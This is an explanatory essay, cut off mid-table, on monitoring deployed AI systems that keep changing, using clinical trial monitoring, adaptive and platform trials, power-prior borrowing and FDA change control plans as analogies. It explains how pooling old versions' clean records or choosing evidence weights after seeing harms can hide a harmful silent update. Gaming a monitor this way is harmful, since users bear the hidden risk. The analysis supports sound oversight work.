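# Monitoring AI systems that keep changing: when safety evidence survives an update

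## What trial monitoring assumes, and how deployed AI breaks the assumption

Safety monitoring means collecting evidence of harm while people use a product, and acting on it. Clinical trials have a highly developed form of monitoring, in which an independent committee reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial early. This method depends on the last patient getting the same treatment as the first, a condition most drug trials easily meet.

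AI systems in public use often violate this assumption. A company that runs a chatbot, a coding assistant or a driving system may alter it every few weeks without changing its name. Evidence from March may then describe a system that nobody can use in June. If the company discards the March evidence, its safety record may never grow long enough to rule out rare harms, but if it keeps that evidence, the old system's good record can obscure a harmful change in the new one.

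### How a data monitoring board works

A data monitoring board, also called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts, mostly clinicians plus a statistician, who review a trial's data as they accumulate. The idea of a formal committee dates to 1967, when an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended one for large heart trials. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that someone had to review the data before the trial ended to protect the patients, and that the people running the trial might not do so objectively.

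A trial starts from a protocol, which fixes who may enrol, which treatment and dose they receive, what the control group receives instead, and which outcomes count. The protocol normally also sets when the board will carry out interim analyses, which are planned reviews of the data before the trial ends. Some trials schedule these by the calendar and others by the amount of information collected, for instance after a certain number of deaths. FDA wants the schedule and the statistical method complete before anyone analyses the results by treatment group, because people who have seen the results can unintentionally bias their choice of rules.

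Early estimates vary widely, so if a trial's results are checked repeatedly, a drug that does nothing has a substantial chance of showing a "significant" benefit at least once. To control this risk, statisticians set a stopping boundary in advance, a threshold for each interim analysis that keeps the chance of a false positive across all the analyses at the planned level. When a result crosses the boundary, the board usually recommends stopping, but it has no obligation to. It might not if, say, a worrying side effect begins to appear just as the benefit looks very strong. FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less rigorous proof of harm than of benefit before a trial stops.

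The treatment in a trial can change while the trial is running. FDA's draft revision of its guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024, not in effect as of July 2026), lists measures a monitoring committee may recommend other than stopping the trial, including a new dose or schedule and the removal of one treatment group. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing unblinded data, meaning results that reveal who received what. Changes go through the committee, which has a written charter, and everyone who later analyses the data can find out when they happened.

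### Why every observation has to concern the same treatment

An interim analysis uses running totals, which are informative about a treatment only if all the data come from that treatment. Suppose 500 patients take a drug at one dose and 10 of them have a serious bleed. The dose is then raised, and 30 of the next 500 patients have one. The running rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, but the rate was 2% at the old dose and is 6% at the new one. A rule that halts the trial at 5% would not stop it, even though every patient now enrolling faces a higher risk than that. The running rate also depends on how many patients enrolled before the switch, which is medically irrelevant, and a later switch would have made the rate even lower.

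The mathematics of AI monitoring contains the same condition. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in steps) that recalculates the harm rate in each declared group of cases after every outcome it retains. To limit false alarms, it divides a fixed error allowance for each group among these checks. The first check gets 1/2 of the allowance, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the *n*th 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 1, so the monitor can check any number of times without exceeding the allowance. But the proof assumes that the outcomes in each group are independent draws with one fixed harm rate. An update that changes the harm rate breaks this assumption, and *Post-Audit Mirage* states explicitly that no conclusion follows for a target that has shifted.

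### The parts of a deployed AI system that can change

An AI product contains more than the model, though people speak of "the model" as if it were the whole product. Following one question through a chatbot makes the other parts easier to see.

A router may first choose which model will handle the user's question. The operator's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, comes before the question. A retrieval component may search a collection of documents and add passages from it. The model then computes an answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The company may have retrained those weights, trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), or stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization). If the task calls for action, software called scaffolding gives the model tools, memory and a loop for working in steps. Filters, often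 separate classifier models, check the question or the answer and may block either. Default settings determine much of the rest, such as how long the model may reason or whether a coding tool asks permission before running a command.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort most of these parts into a model layer (the weights) and a system layer (prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and computing budgets). They add a surface layer for differences between a company's chatbot and the programming interface (API) it sells to developers. They point out that current governance obligations apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer. Their examples show how much two services with the same model name can differ. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without it. Two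 hosting companies, Together AI and Groq, serve the same open model from the same weights, one at a stated numerical precision and the other at an undisclosed one.

The sensible unit for safety evidence is therefore the whole configuration. A *version* is one exact combination of weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing, default settings, and any retrieval and scaffolding. An *update* is a change to any part of that combination, even if the weights stay the same. Some updates are *silent*, meaning that no public disclosure ties the change to a named version and date.

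This definition is strict enough that correcting a typo in the system prompt creates a new version, and an engineer could fairly object to that. Evidence from an earlier version can still count towards a claim about the current one, but this carry-over needs a reason. The reason may be short for a typo, but it will take longer for a new filter or a new set of tools, and sometimes there will be no good reason. All or part of the evidence count then has to start again, which is called a reset.

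Shared names make it easy to skip this step. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a developer who tests "the model" and a customer who uses "the model", where the shared noun is the only link between the two. On Reynolds's account, two findings join into one argument only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the gap. The paper starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the rule "emeralds are green" and equally fits the rule "green if first examined before a certain future date, blue otherwise". No number of green emeralds examined before that date can separate the two rules. The second rule is implausible for emeralds, but software's behaviour really can switch on a given day, so a monitor has to take that kind of rule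 seriously.

A mismatch can arise without anyone making a mistake. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an outside audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, tested in the configuration available to app developers. The audit found that the model confidently made things up when it should have been cautious, and refused too often when caution was unnecessary. The paper does not dispute the vendor's own results, which came from private configurations, and both sets of findings can be correct. But only the audit's findings apply to the configuration that outside developers can build on, and the paper recommends that reliability audits target that configuration.

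### Three versions with clean records

A clean record can only put an upper limit on the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The paper gives a formula, credited to Hanley and now usually called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

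If each case independently has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose an AI system has gone through three versions, and auditors examined 10,000 sessions of each and found no serious harm. Pooling all 30,000 sessions gives an upper bound on the rate of serious harm of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Using only the 10,000 sessions from the third version, the only one still in service, gives a bound three times as high, 3/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300.

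The pooled bound looks more impressive, but it can be badly wrong about the current version. For several possible true rates, the table gives the chance that all 10,000 of the third version's sessions would be clean.

| True rate of serious harm in version three | Compared with the pooled bound | Expected harms in 10,000 sessions | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | equal | 1 | 37% |
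| 1 in 5,000 | twice as high | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 3,300 | three times as high | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | five times as high | 5 | 0.7% |

If the current version's true rate of harmful events were 1 in 5,000, twice the pooled upper bound, there would still be more than a one in eight chance of observing none.

The pooled figure is still a valid bound on the average rate of harm over the 30,000 sessions. If the first two versions were harmless and the third harms 1 session in 5,000, the average is 1 in 15,000, which is within the limit. But next week's users will all get version three, so they will face the 1 in 5,000 rate rather than the average.

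Resetting at every update also limits what the company can claim. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000 without carry-over, the current version needs 30,000 clean sessions. If an update arrives after every 10,000 audited sessions, no version reaches that number, and the company can never claim a bound better than 1 in 3,300, however many years of clean operation it has. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers another way to measure the loss, which is to calculate how strongly a result favours one harm rate over a rate half as large. A clean record of 30,000 sessions on a single version favours a rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 5,000 by about 20 to 1, while a clean record of 10,000 favours it by only 2.7 to 1.

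The same comparison gives a reason not to overreact to the first incident after an update. One harm in those 10,000 sessions would slightly favour the *lower* rate, because one is the number expected at that rate. The harm would still matter for other reasons. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes, testers who can reproduce a harmful output can answer a question that they could not answer with any clean result, whatever the rate.

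All these figures are also a best case, because they assume that the sessions are independent and that the auditors recognise every serious harm they see. If the auditors catch only half of them, both bounds double.

### When the users change and the system does not

Monitoring data can change because the system changes. It can also change because different people start using the system, or because the same people start using it for something else.

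*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts, at a constant threshold, from a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases in 2020 to 21% in the three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Wong and colleagues attribute the rise to sicker patients, who made up more of the total once hospitals cancelled planned surgery. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. But anyone who had installed an update that month and watched only the alert count could easily have blamed the update.

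A randomised trial guards against this confusion with a control group. FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks anyway, so the board can't attribute any single one to the drug and instead compares the numbers in the two groups. Anything that changes the patient population as a whole should affect both groups alike. A company loses this comparison if it moves all its users to a new AI version at once. It can keep the comparison by leaving a random share of users on the old version for a few weeks, at least for harms common enough to show up in that time.

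Without a control group, it is hard to tell from the description of a change whether the data will shift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a monitoring system that looked for changes in the hospital data used by clinical AI models. The system found no shift when two hospitals replaced a standard blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, but it did find a shift at another hospital where staff had only changed how many of two other blood tests they ordered.

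Both kinds of change can happen together. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a new test, at several sites, of an updated commercial sepsis program. The program's performance still varied with how common sepsis was among the patients it scored. A new test of the version a hospital uses can therefore still mislead the hospital if its patients differ from those in the test.

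The number of reported problems can change even when the system and its users have not. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that press attention and lawsuits can increase the number of reported side effects. A chatbot in the news will presumably receive more complaints too, whether or not it has become worse.

A harmful update calls for a rollback or a repair. If a new population starts using the system, investigators need new evidence even though the software hasn't changed. If reports of harm surge, they need a better estimate of how much the system is used, so they can calculate the rate of harm. To tell these cases apart, and to judge whether anyone was justified in relying on the older evidence, an investigator needs the same facts about a drug trial, a medical device, a car or a chatbot. They need to know whether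 the change was in the system, its users or the way people counted harm, which evidence those in charge kept and which they began collecting again, who made that decision, and what happened next.

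## Adaptive and platform trials: changing a study without losing its evidence

Drug trials sometimes have to change while they are running. The planners may have misjudged how many control patients would die, or which of two doses would work better. An adaptive trial lets them correct such misjudgements partway through and keep the data they already have, as long as they planned for the change in advance. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data accumulating from the trial's own patients.

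That guidance is still current, and FDA listed it as final in September 2026. An international version is further behind. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules, endorsed a draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in June 2025. FDA published the draft that September, marked "Not for implementation". *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. ICH's Assembly adopted a different guideline as final in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, and next meets in November.

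### What an adaptive trial may change

The number of patients is the simplest thing to change. A trial of eliprodil, a drug for severe head injury, began with a target of 400 patients because its planners were very unsure how those on placebo would fare. They raised the target to 450 based on a planned look at the outcomes of both groups combined.

A trial can also drop doses or whole treatment groups ("arms"). One trial of a human papillomavirus vaccine started with three dose formulations and used an interim analysis to choose which one to continue. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, compared several treatments with one shared control group and could drop treatments that were doing badly. Some designs restrict later enrolment to a subgroup that seems to benefit most, such as patients with a certain genetic marker.

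Response-adaptive randomisation, which makes new patients more likely to get whichever treatment has done better so far, is controversial. FDA notes that some researchers think inconclusive interim results should not influence anyone's treatment, and that the gain in efficiency in two-arm trials may be too small to justify the method.

All these adaptations change how many people get a treatment, or which people. None of them changes the treatment.

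### Why the rules come before the data

Suppose investigators look at a drug trial's results halfway through and use the apparent benefit to decide how many more patients to enrol. They then analyse all the data as if they had planned that number from the start. If the drug does nothing, the chance of a false positive should be 2.5%, but the FDA warns that this procedure can more than double it, because the usual test assumes that the number of patients added did not depend on the earlier results.

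A standard remedy is to fix each half's weight before the trial begins. The statistician turns each half's result into a *z*-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, both scores follow the same bell curve, however many patients the second half has. With equal weights the combined score is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2, which also follows that curve, so the usual threshold of 1.96 still produces false positives only 2.5% of the time. Scores of 1.0 and 2.0, for example, combine to 2.12, which is above the threshold, so the trial succeeds. But if the second half turns out much larger than planned, each patient in it counts for less than a patient in the first.

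When investigators choose the best-looking arm halfway through a trial, an ordinary estimate of its effect that includes the early data will tend to be too high, because the winner probably had some good luck as well as a good effect. Investigators can correct for this if they wrote down the selection rule. If they just looked at the results and chose what seemed sensible, a statistician can't calculate how often they would have chosen differently.

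Some adaptations are much safer. The eliprodil trial's planners looked at pooled outcomes from the drug and placebo groups, so a promising result for the drug could not have led them to enlarge the trial. The FDA says that planned changes based on pooled data have little or no effect on the false-positive rate.

The rules leave room for judgement. A trial might plan to keep the more effective of two doses, then find that they work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected side effect. ICH recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the monitoring board departs from the rule in a case like this, and wants the plan to list the factors that could justify a departure.

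### RECOVERY, a trial with a changing list of drugs

A platform trial keeps one organisation and usually one shared control group while treatments enter and leave. RECOVERY, a British trial for patients in hospital with COVID-19, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. The table shows deaths within 28 days for four of its treatments, from the trial's published reports.

| Treatment | Opened | Closed | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths with usual care |
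|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, a steroid | 19 March 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment | 19 March 2020 | 29 June 2020 | 374 of 1,616 (23%) | 767 of 3,424 (22%) |
| Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug | 25 March 2020 | 5 June 2020 | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) |
| Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug | 23 April 2020 | 24 January 2021 | 621 of 2,022 (31%) | 729 of 2,094 (35%) |

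Doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was getting, but the investigators did not know the death rates by group. The data monitoring board reviewed those rates about every two weeks and was responsible for alerting the investigators if the evidence on deaths became strong enough to change treatment around the world. ICH strongly recommends keeping such interim results from investigators even when everyone knows the individual treatments, because a poor early result can discourage doctors from enrolling patients and make the later data worse.

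At the start of the pandemic nobody could say how large the trial should be. The steering committee later calculated, without seeing the results, that 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. It closed the dexamethasone arm once more than 2,000 patients had joined. In the analysis that followed, dexamethasone cut the death rate by 17% after adjustment for age (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Patients who needed no oxygen got no clear benefit. Slightly more of them died with the drug (17.8% against 14.0%), but that difference could easily be chance.

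The investigators dropped hydroxychloroquine from the trial because of its results. On 4 June the British medicines regulator asked the board to review the data, and the board recommended that the chief investigators look at the death rates for that drug themselves. They saw no benefit and closed the arm the next day. An unscheduled stop would be a serious problem if the investigators were claiming that the drug worked, but stopping because a drug looks useless can't produce a false claim of success. For this reason, FDA lets monitoring boards treat rules for this kind of stop as guidelines.

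### Which control patients count

The table shows 4,321 usual-care patients for dexamethasone but only 3,155 for hydroxychloroquine, though the two drugs were tested over largely overlapping periods. RECOVERY counted a usual-care patient as a control for a drug only if they could have been randomised to it at the time. Anyone who enrolled before hydroxychloroquine was available, or whose medical history ruled it out, was excluded from its controls.

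An invented example shows what this prevents. A trial enrols 1,000 control patients in the spring, and 250 die. Care improves over the summer, and 200 of the 1,000 control patients enrolled in the autumn die. The trial also adds an ineffective new drug in the autumn, and 200 of the 1,000 patients given it die. The drug shows no effect when compared with the autumn controls, but seems to prevent one death in nine when compared with all 2,000 controls, whose death rate is 22.5%.

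RECOVERY itself changed usual care in this way. Hospitals adopted dexamethasone within weeks of the result, and 82% of the patients in the tocilizumab comparison were receiving steroids. FDA describes a trial designed to allow such a change, PREVAIL II, which tested a treatment for Ebola. Once a drug had proved effective, the trial could add it to the control group's standard care or replace that care with it.

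Control patients who enrolled before a new arm opened are called non-concurrent controls, and statisticians disagree about using them. These patients agreed to take part, and ignoring their data means enrolling more people, which may be impossible with a rare disease. Those in favour argue that a statistical model can remove the effect of time. Suppose drug A was in the trial throughout and drug B joined late. In the early period, A's death rate was 3 percentage points below the control group's. In the later period, B's death rate was 1 point below A's. Adding the two differences puts B's death rate 4 points below the control group's, and this indirect estimate can supplement the direct comparison of B with the controls who enrolled at the same time.

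The calculation depends on A having the same advantage over the control group in both periods. If hospitals started giving every patient something that works the same way as A, that advantage might have fallen to zero. B would then be only 1 point better than control, and the indirect estimate would be four times the true difference. This can't be detected from the early data, and it can be detected from the later data only if there are enough of them. But with that much later data, the early controls are hardly needed. Concurrent controls therefore seem the better choice for the main analysis, with the earlier patients as a supplement. ICH raises a similar concern about response-adaptive randomisation. If early patients are sicker and more likely to get the control treatment than later ones, a useless drug will look effective.

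### Amendments nobody planned

A protocol amendment changes the written plan of a trial that is already running. ICH's draft on adaptive designs excludes unplanned amendments, even those a monitoring board proposes after an unexpected interim result. FDA gives the most weight to where the reason for the change came from.

Suppose another study finds that a similar drug damages the liver, and the investigators respond by excluding patients with liver disease. Their own results did not influence the change, so the usual statistics remain valid and FDA will often accept it. But it is very hard to prove that the other study was the only reason for the change unless the company had no access to its own results by group. If those results did influence the change, the false-positive rate is hard to determine. FDA strongly discourages companies from making such a change before discussing it with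 the agency, as long as patients' safety allows the delay.

When a trial is amended partway through, the analysis has to compare drug with placebo separately before and after the amendment, then combine the two comparisons. Suppose a trial gives 500 patients a drug and 500 a placebo, and 50 die on the drug (10%) and 60 on the placebo (12%). An amendment then admits sicker patients and assigns twice as many to the drug as to the placebo. Of the next 1,000 patients on the drug, 200 die (20%), and of the next 500 on the placebo, 120 die (24%). In both periods the drug cut the death rate by a sixth. But if the statistician pools all the patients, 250 of 1,500 died on the drug (16.7%) and 180 of 1,000 on the placebo (18%), a reduction of only 7%. Pooling understates the benefit by more than half because sicker patients make up a larger share of the drug group than of the placebo group.

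Combining results from different stages of a trial makes sense only if the stages seem to be estimating the same thing. ICH wants regulators to consider any difference between the stages alongside what changed and who had seen which data. It also wants companies to discuss in advance whether each stage is large enough for this check. Small stages often won't have enough data for it.

### When the treatment itself changes

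The comparison with adaptive trials fails for AI updates. Patients who joined the dexamethasone arm in June got the same drug at the same dose as those who joined in March. In the vaccine trial, the investigators chose a formulation that had been in the study from the first day, so they could use its data from before and after the choice. A new version of a chatbot has no earlier data because no one was using it before the update.

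The closest equivalent of an AI update in a platform trial is a new arm. When tocilizumab joined RECOVERY, the trial's staff, rules and data systems were already in place, but dexamethasone's results did not count as evidence for it. Tocilizumab started with no patients and was compared with its own controls. By this standard, every AI update would need entirely new safety evidence.

That would be too strict for a small update such as a corrected typo, since two successive versions can be far more alike than two unrelated drugs. But the old version's record is probably weaker evidence about the new version than the same amount of data on the new version would be. Statisticians have a similar problem when they add data from an earlier trial to a current one, a practice they call borrowing.

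ICH sets demanding conditions for borrowing old data. A company has to explain why it can't run a large enough trial without the old data. It must show that the patients, their other care and the outcomes measured are similar enough, and list every potentially relevant source, including those it decided not to use. These conditions are not settled. According to a footnote, ICH's members have not fully agreed on the section about Bayesian methods, which covers borrowing. In August 2026 the European Medicines Agency's page on the draft, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still carried a request for further examples of where such methods could be used.

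### The power prior

The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, gives old data a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the old data, and a weight of 1 treats them as if they came from the current version.

Suppose an old version of an AI system caused 2 harms in 20,000 uses, and the new version has caused 3 in 5,000. If harms happen independently at a rate *r* per use, the probability of the old result is proportional to *r*² × e^(−20,000*r*). The method raises this expression to the power *a*, the weight, which gives *r*^(2*a*) × e^(−20,000*ar*). That is the expression for 2*a* harms in 20,000*a* uses, so a weight of 0.25 turns the old record into half a harm in 5,000 uses. Multiplying by the matching expression for the new data, and treating all rates as equally plausible beforehand, gives a most probable rate of

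(3 + 2*a*) / (5,000 + 20,000*a*).

| Weight on the old data | Harms counted | Uses counted | Estimate per 10,000 uses | 95% upper limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 10,000 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 25,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The harms are the same in every row, but the estimate falls by two thirds. The upper limit falls even faster, because the old data also make the estimate look more certain. When the old data get full weight, the upper limit is below 6 per 10,000, the rate observed in the new version.

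It isn't even clear that the new version is worse. It accounts for 5,000 of the 25,000 uses, so if both versions had the same rate of harm, each of the five harms would have a one in five chance of occurring in the new version. The chance that three or more would occur there is about 6%. That is suspicious, but a company releasing many updates would sometimes see it by luck.

### Choosing the weight

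One way to choose the weight is to ask experts how similar the two versions are and fix a number before the new data arrive. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but the company can calculate the consequences of each choice in advance. Suppose it will withdraw the new version if the estimate exceeds 3 per 10,000 after 5,000 uses. The next table shows how often it would do so if the new version's true rate were 6 per 10,000, and if it were 1 per 10,000, the rate observed in the old version.

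| Weight | Harms needed for withdrawal | Chance of withdrawal, true rate 6 per 10,000 | Chance of withdrawal, true rate 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 80% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 8% | about 0.001% |

If the company gave the old data full weight, it would almost never withdraw a harmless update, but it would miss a sixfold increase in harm more than nine times in ten. If it ignored the old data, it would catch most increases of that size but withdraw one harmless update in eleven. The right weight depends on which mistake is worse. For severe harms, I expect most people outside the company would prefer the false alarms.

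Another option is to set the weight with a formula, fixed in advance, that counts the old record for less if the new results conflict with it. ICH wants the plan to state the maximum amount of borrowing, how it will shrink as the conflict grows, and when it will stop. This method is weak for rare harms because conflict takes a long time to show. If the new version's true rate were 3 per 10,000, three times the old one, there would be a 56% chance of seeing no more than one harm in the first 5,000 uses. Those results would show little or no conflict, so the formula would keep giving the old data a high weight.

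Choosing the weight after seeing the data is much worse than either, because whoever chooses it can pick the conclusion. In the example, any weight above 0.375 brings the estimate below 3 per 10,000 and keeps the new version in service. An engineer who sincerely believes that the update was minor could easily settle on 0.5 after seeing three harms, even if they would have accepted 0.25 just as readily the week before. At 0.5 the estimate is 2.7 and the version stays, while at 0.25 it is 3.5 and the company withdraws it.

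Outsiders can check for this if the company publishes the date it fixed the weight and the results at several other weights. ICH asks for these alternative analyses and for one with no borrowing. Without borrowing, the new version's data here support only an estimate of 6 harms per 10,000 uses, with an upper limit of 15.5.

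## A lung-disease test updated under a pre-authorised change plan

A company that changes a program for reading medical scans can test the new version on scans it already has, from patients whose diagnoses it knows. It can therefore discard the old version's results and reuse the same test, whereas a company that changes a drug has to find new patients to try it on.

IMVARIA, a company in California, updated Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. It did not need a new authorisation from FDA, because FDA had authorised a plan for such updates, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), together with the original program.

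### From a proposal to a legal route

A US device maker normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 FDA took a median of 151 days to clear machine learning-enabled devices through its usual route, the 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The median was 372 days for the De Novo route, which is for devices with no such equivalent. If each retraining needed a new 510(k), a company that retrained its software twice a year would have an application under review for about ten months of the year.

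In April 2019 FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing a device's future changes as part of its original application. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and replaced it in December 2024 with the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final text stayed close to the draft but widened its scope from machine learning to AI generally. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, identified the final text's section on version control as new.

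FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three-part plan as the December version. The law firm Knobbe Martens dates the current version to 18 August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the earlier version did.

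The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan is legally binding. If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The company must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same changes.

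A change plan typically includes retraining on new data of the same kind. A company may also plan to accept images from another make of scanner, add a limited new input such as the patient's age, or improve performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device has to keep its intended use, and it almost always has to cover the same medical conditions and patient groups.

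The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from its developers. It compares each new version with both the original device and the current version, which helps to catch bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over several updates that each passed their own test.

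If a new version fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company has to record the result and leave the old version in place. But it may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A company could abuse this exception, because an update that fails 95% of the time has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two tests.

The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then covers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

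Under a plan, the company still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA, but it keeps that evidence in its own files. FDA does not intend to review those changes again when the company next applies for something else. FDA therefore approves the tests and the criteria for passing them, and the company judges whether each update passes. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on how much discretion the plan leaves to the company.

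One safeguard helps stop unreviewed changes from spreading to other products. A company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with a device that has a change plan must use the version FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### One change inside a plan and one outside it

FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical example of intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker has a plan to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. To pass, the new version must significantly reduce the false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The maker collects the data and retrains the model,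 and the new version meets both conditions. The maker then updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without applying to FDA.

In another scenario, the maker retrains the same model. The false-alarm rate and sensitivity haven't changed, but the software can now, unexpectedly, predict that a patient will become unstable. To advertise this, the maker needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A nurse who acts on a prediction is also using the device differently from one who responds to an emergency already under way.

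A listed change can also fall outside the plan. In FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the maker had authorisation to retrain the model for a particular group of patients. But it then had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol to judge whether the software was right. FDA had not agreed to that standard, so the maker needed a new application.

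### What users learn about each version

FDA wants the label to tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the company should describe what it did, how well the device now performs and which data it used. It should leave out planned changes it has not yet made, because these could mislead people about the version they have. If the device must carry a unique identifier, a new version or model needs a new identifier. The plan has its own title and version number, which FDA cites in the authorisation letter.

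FDA also suggests questions for companies to answer when they write a protocol, including how users will see which version produced a result, how the company will track harmful events for different updates, and when it would return to an earlier version. Without the version number, a report of a missed diagnosis isn't evidence about any particular version.

### How Fibresolve changed

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a serious lung disease that doctors have to distinguish from more than 200 others. A chest scan is sometimes enough to do this, but even experts agree only moderately on what these scans show. The next step may be a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death.

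*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA updated its program for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA. In 2024, the FDA authorised version 1 and the plan for later changes through De Novo request DEN220040. Version 1 uses a neural network to analyse the whole scan and gives a yes-or-no answer on IPF.

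Version 2 keeps that network and adds another, a vision transformer, which relates each part of the image to all the others. The new network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Version 2 combines the output of both networks, but if any of the three patient details is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

The company trained the new network on the same group of more than 2,000 US patients it had used for version 1. The extra measurements were available for 63% of the training cases. None of the training patients was in the test group, which came from PUFAIR, the study that supported the original authorisation.

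PUFAIR included 300 patients from two US centres, 83 with IPF and 217 with other lung diseases. Specialists had made each diagnosis in a joint discussion, using lung tissue from surgery in 94.7% of cases. These diagnoses are an unusually reliable reference for testing diagnostic software, and assembling such a set again would be slow and expensive.

### The same patients, scored twice

Version 2 had to meet the endpoints set for the original device. It had to identify more than 30% of patients with IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of patients without it (its specificity). The sensitivity threshold is presumably low because the program is an aid used before biopsy, and doctors can still investigate a patient it misses.

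The company also had to show that neither figure for version 2 was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's, a non-inferiority margin it had fixed in its protocol. The table gives the results for all patients and for those with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
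|---|---|---|---|
| All with IPF, identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
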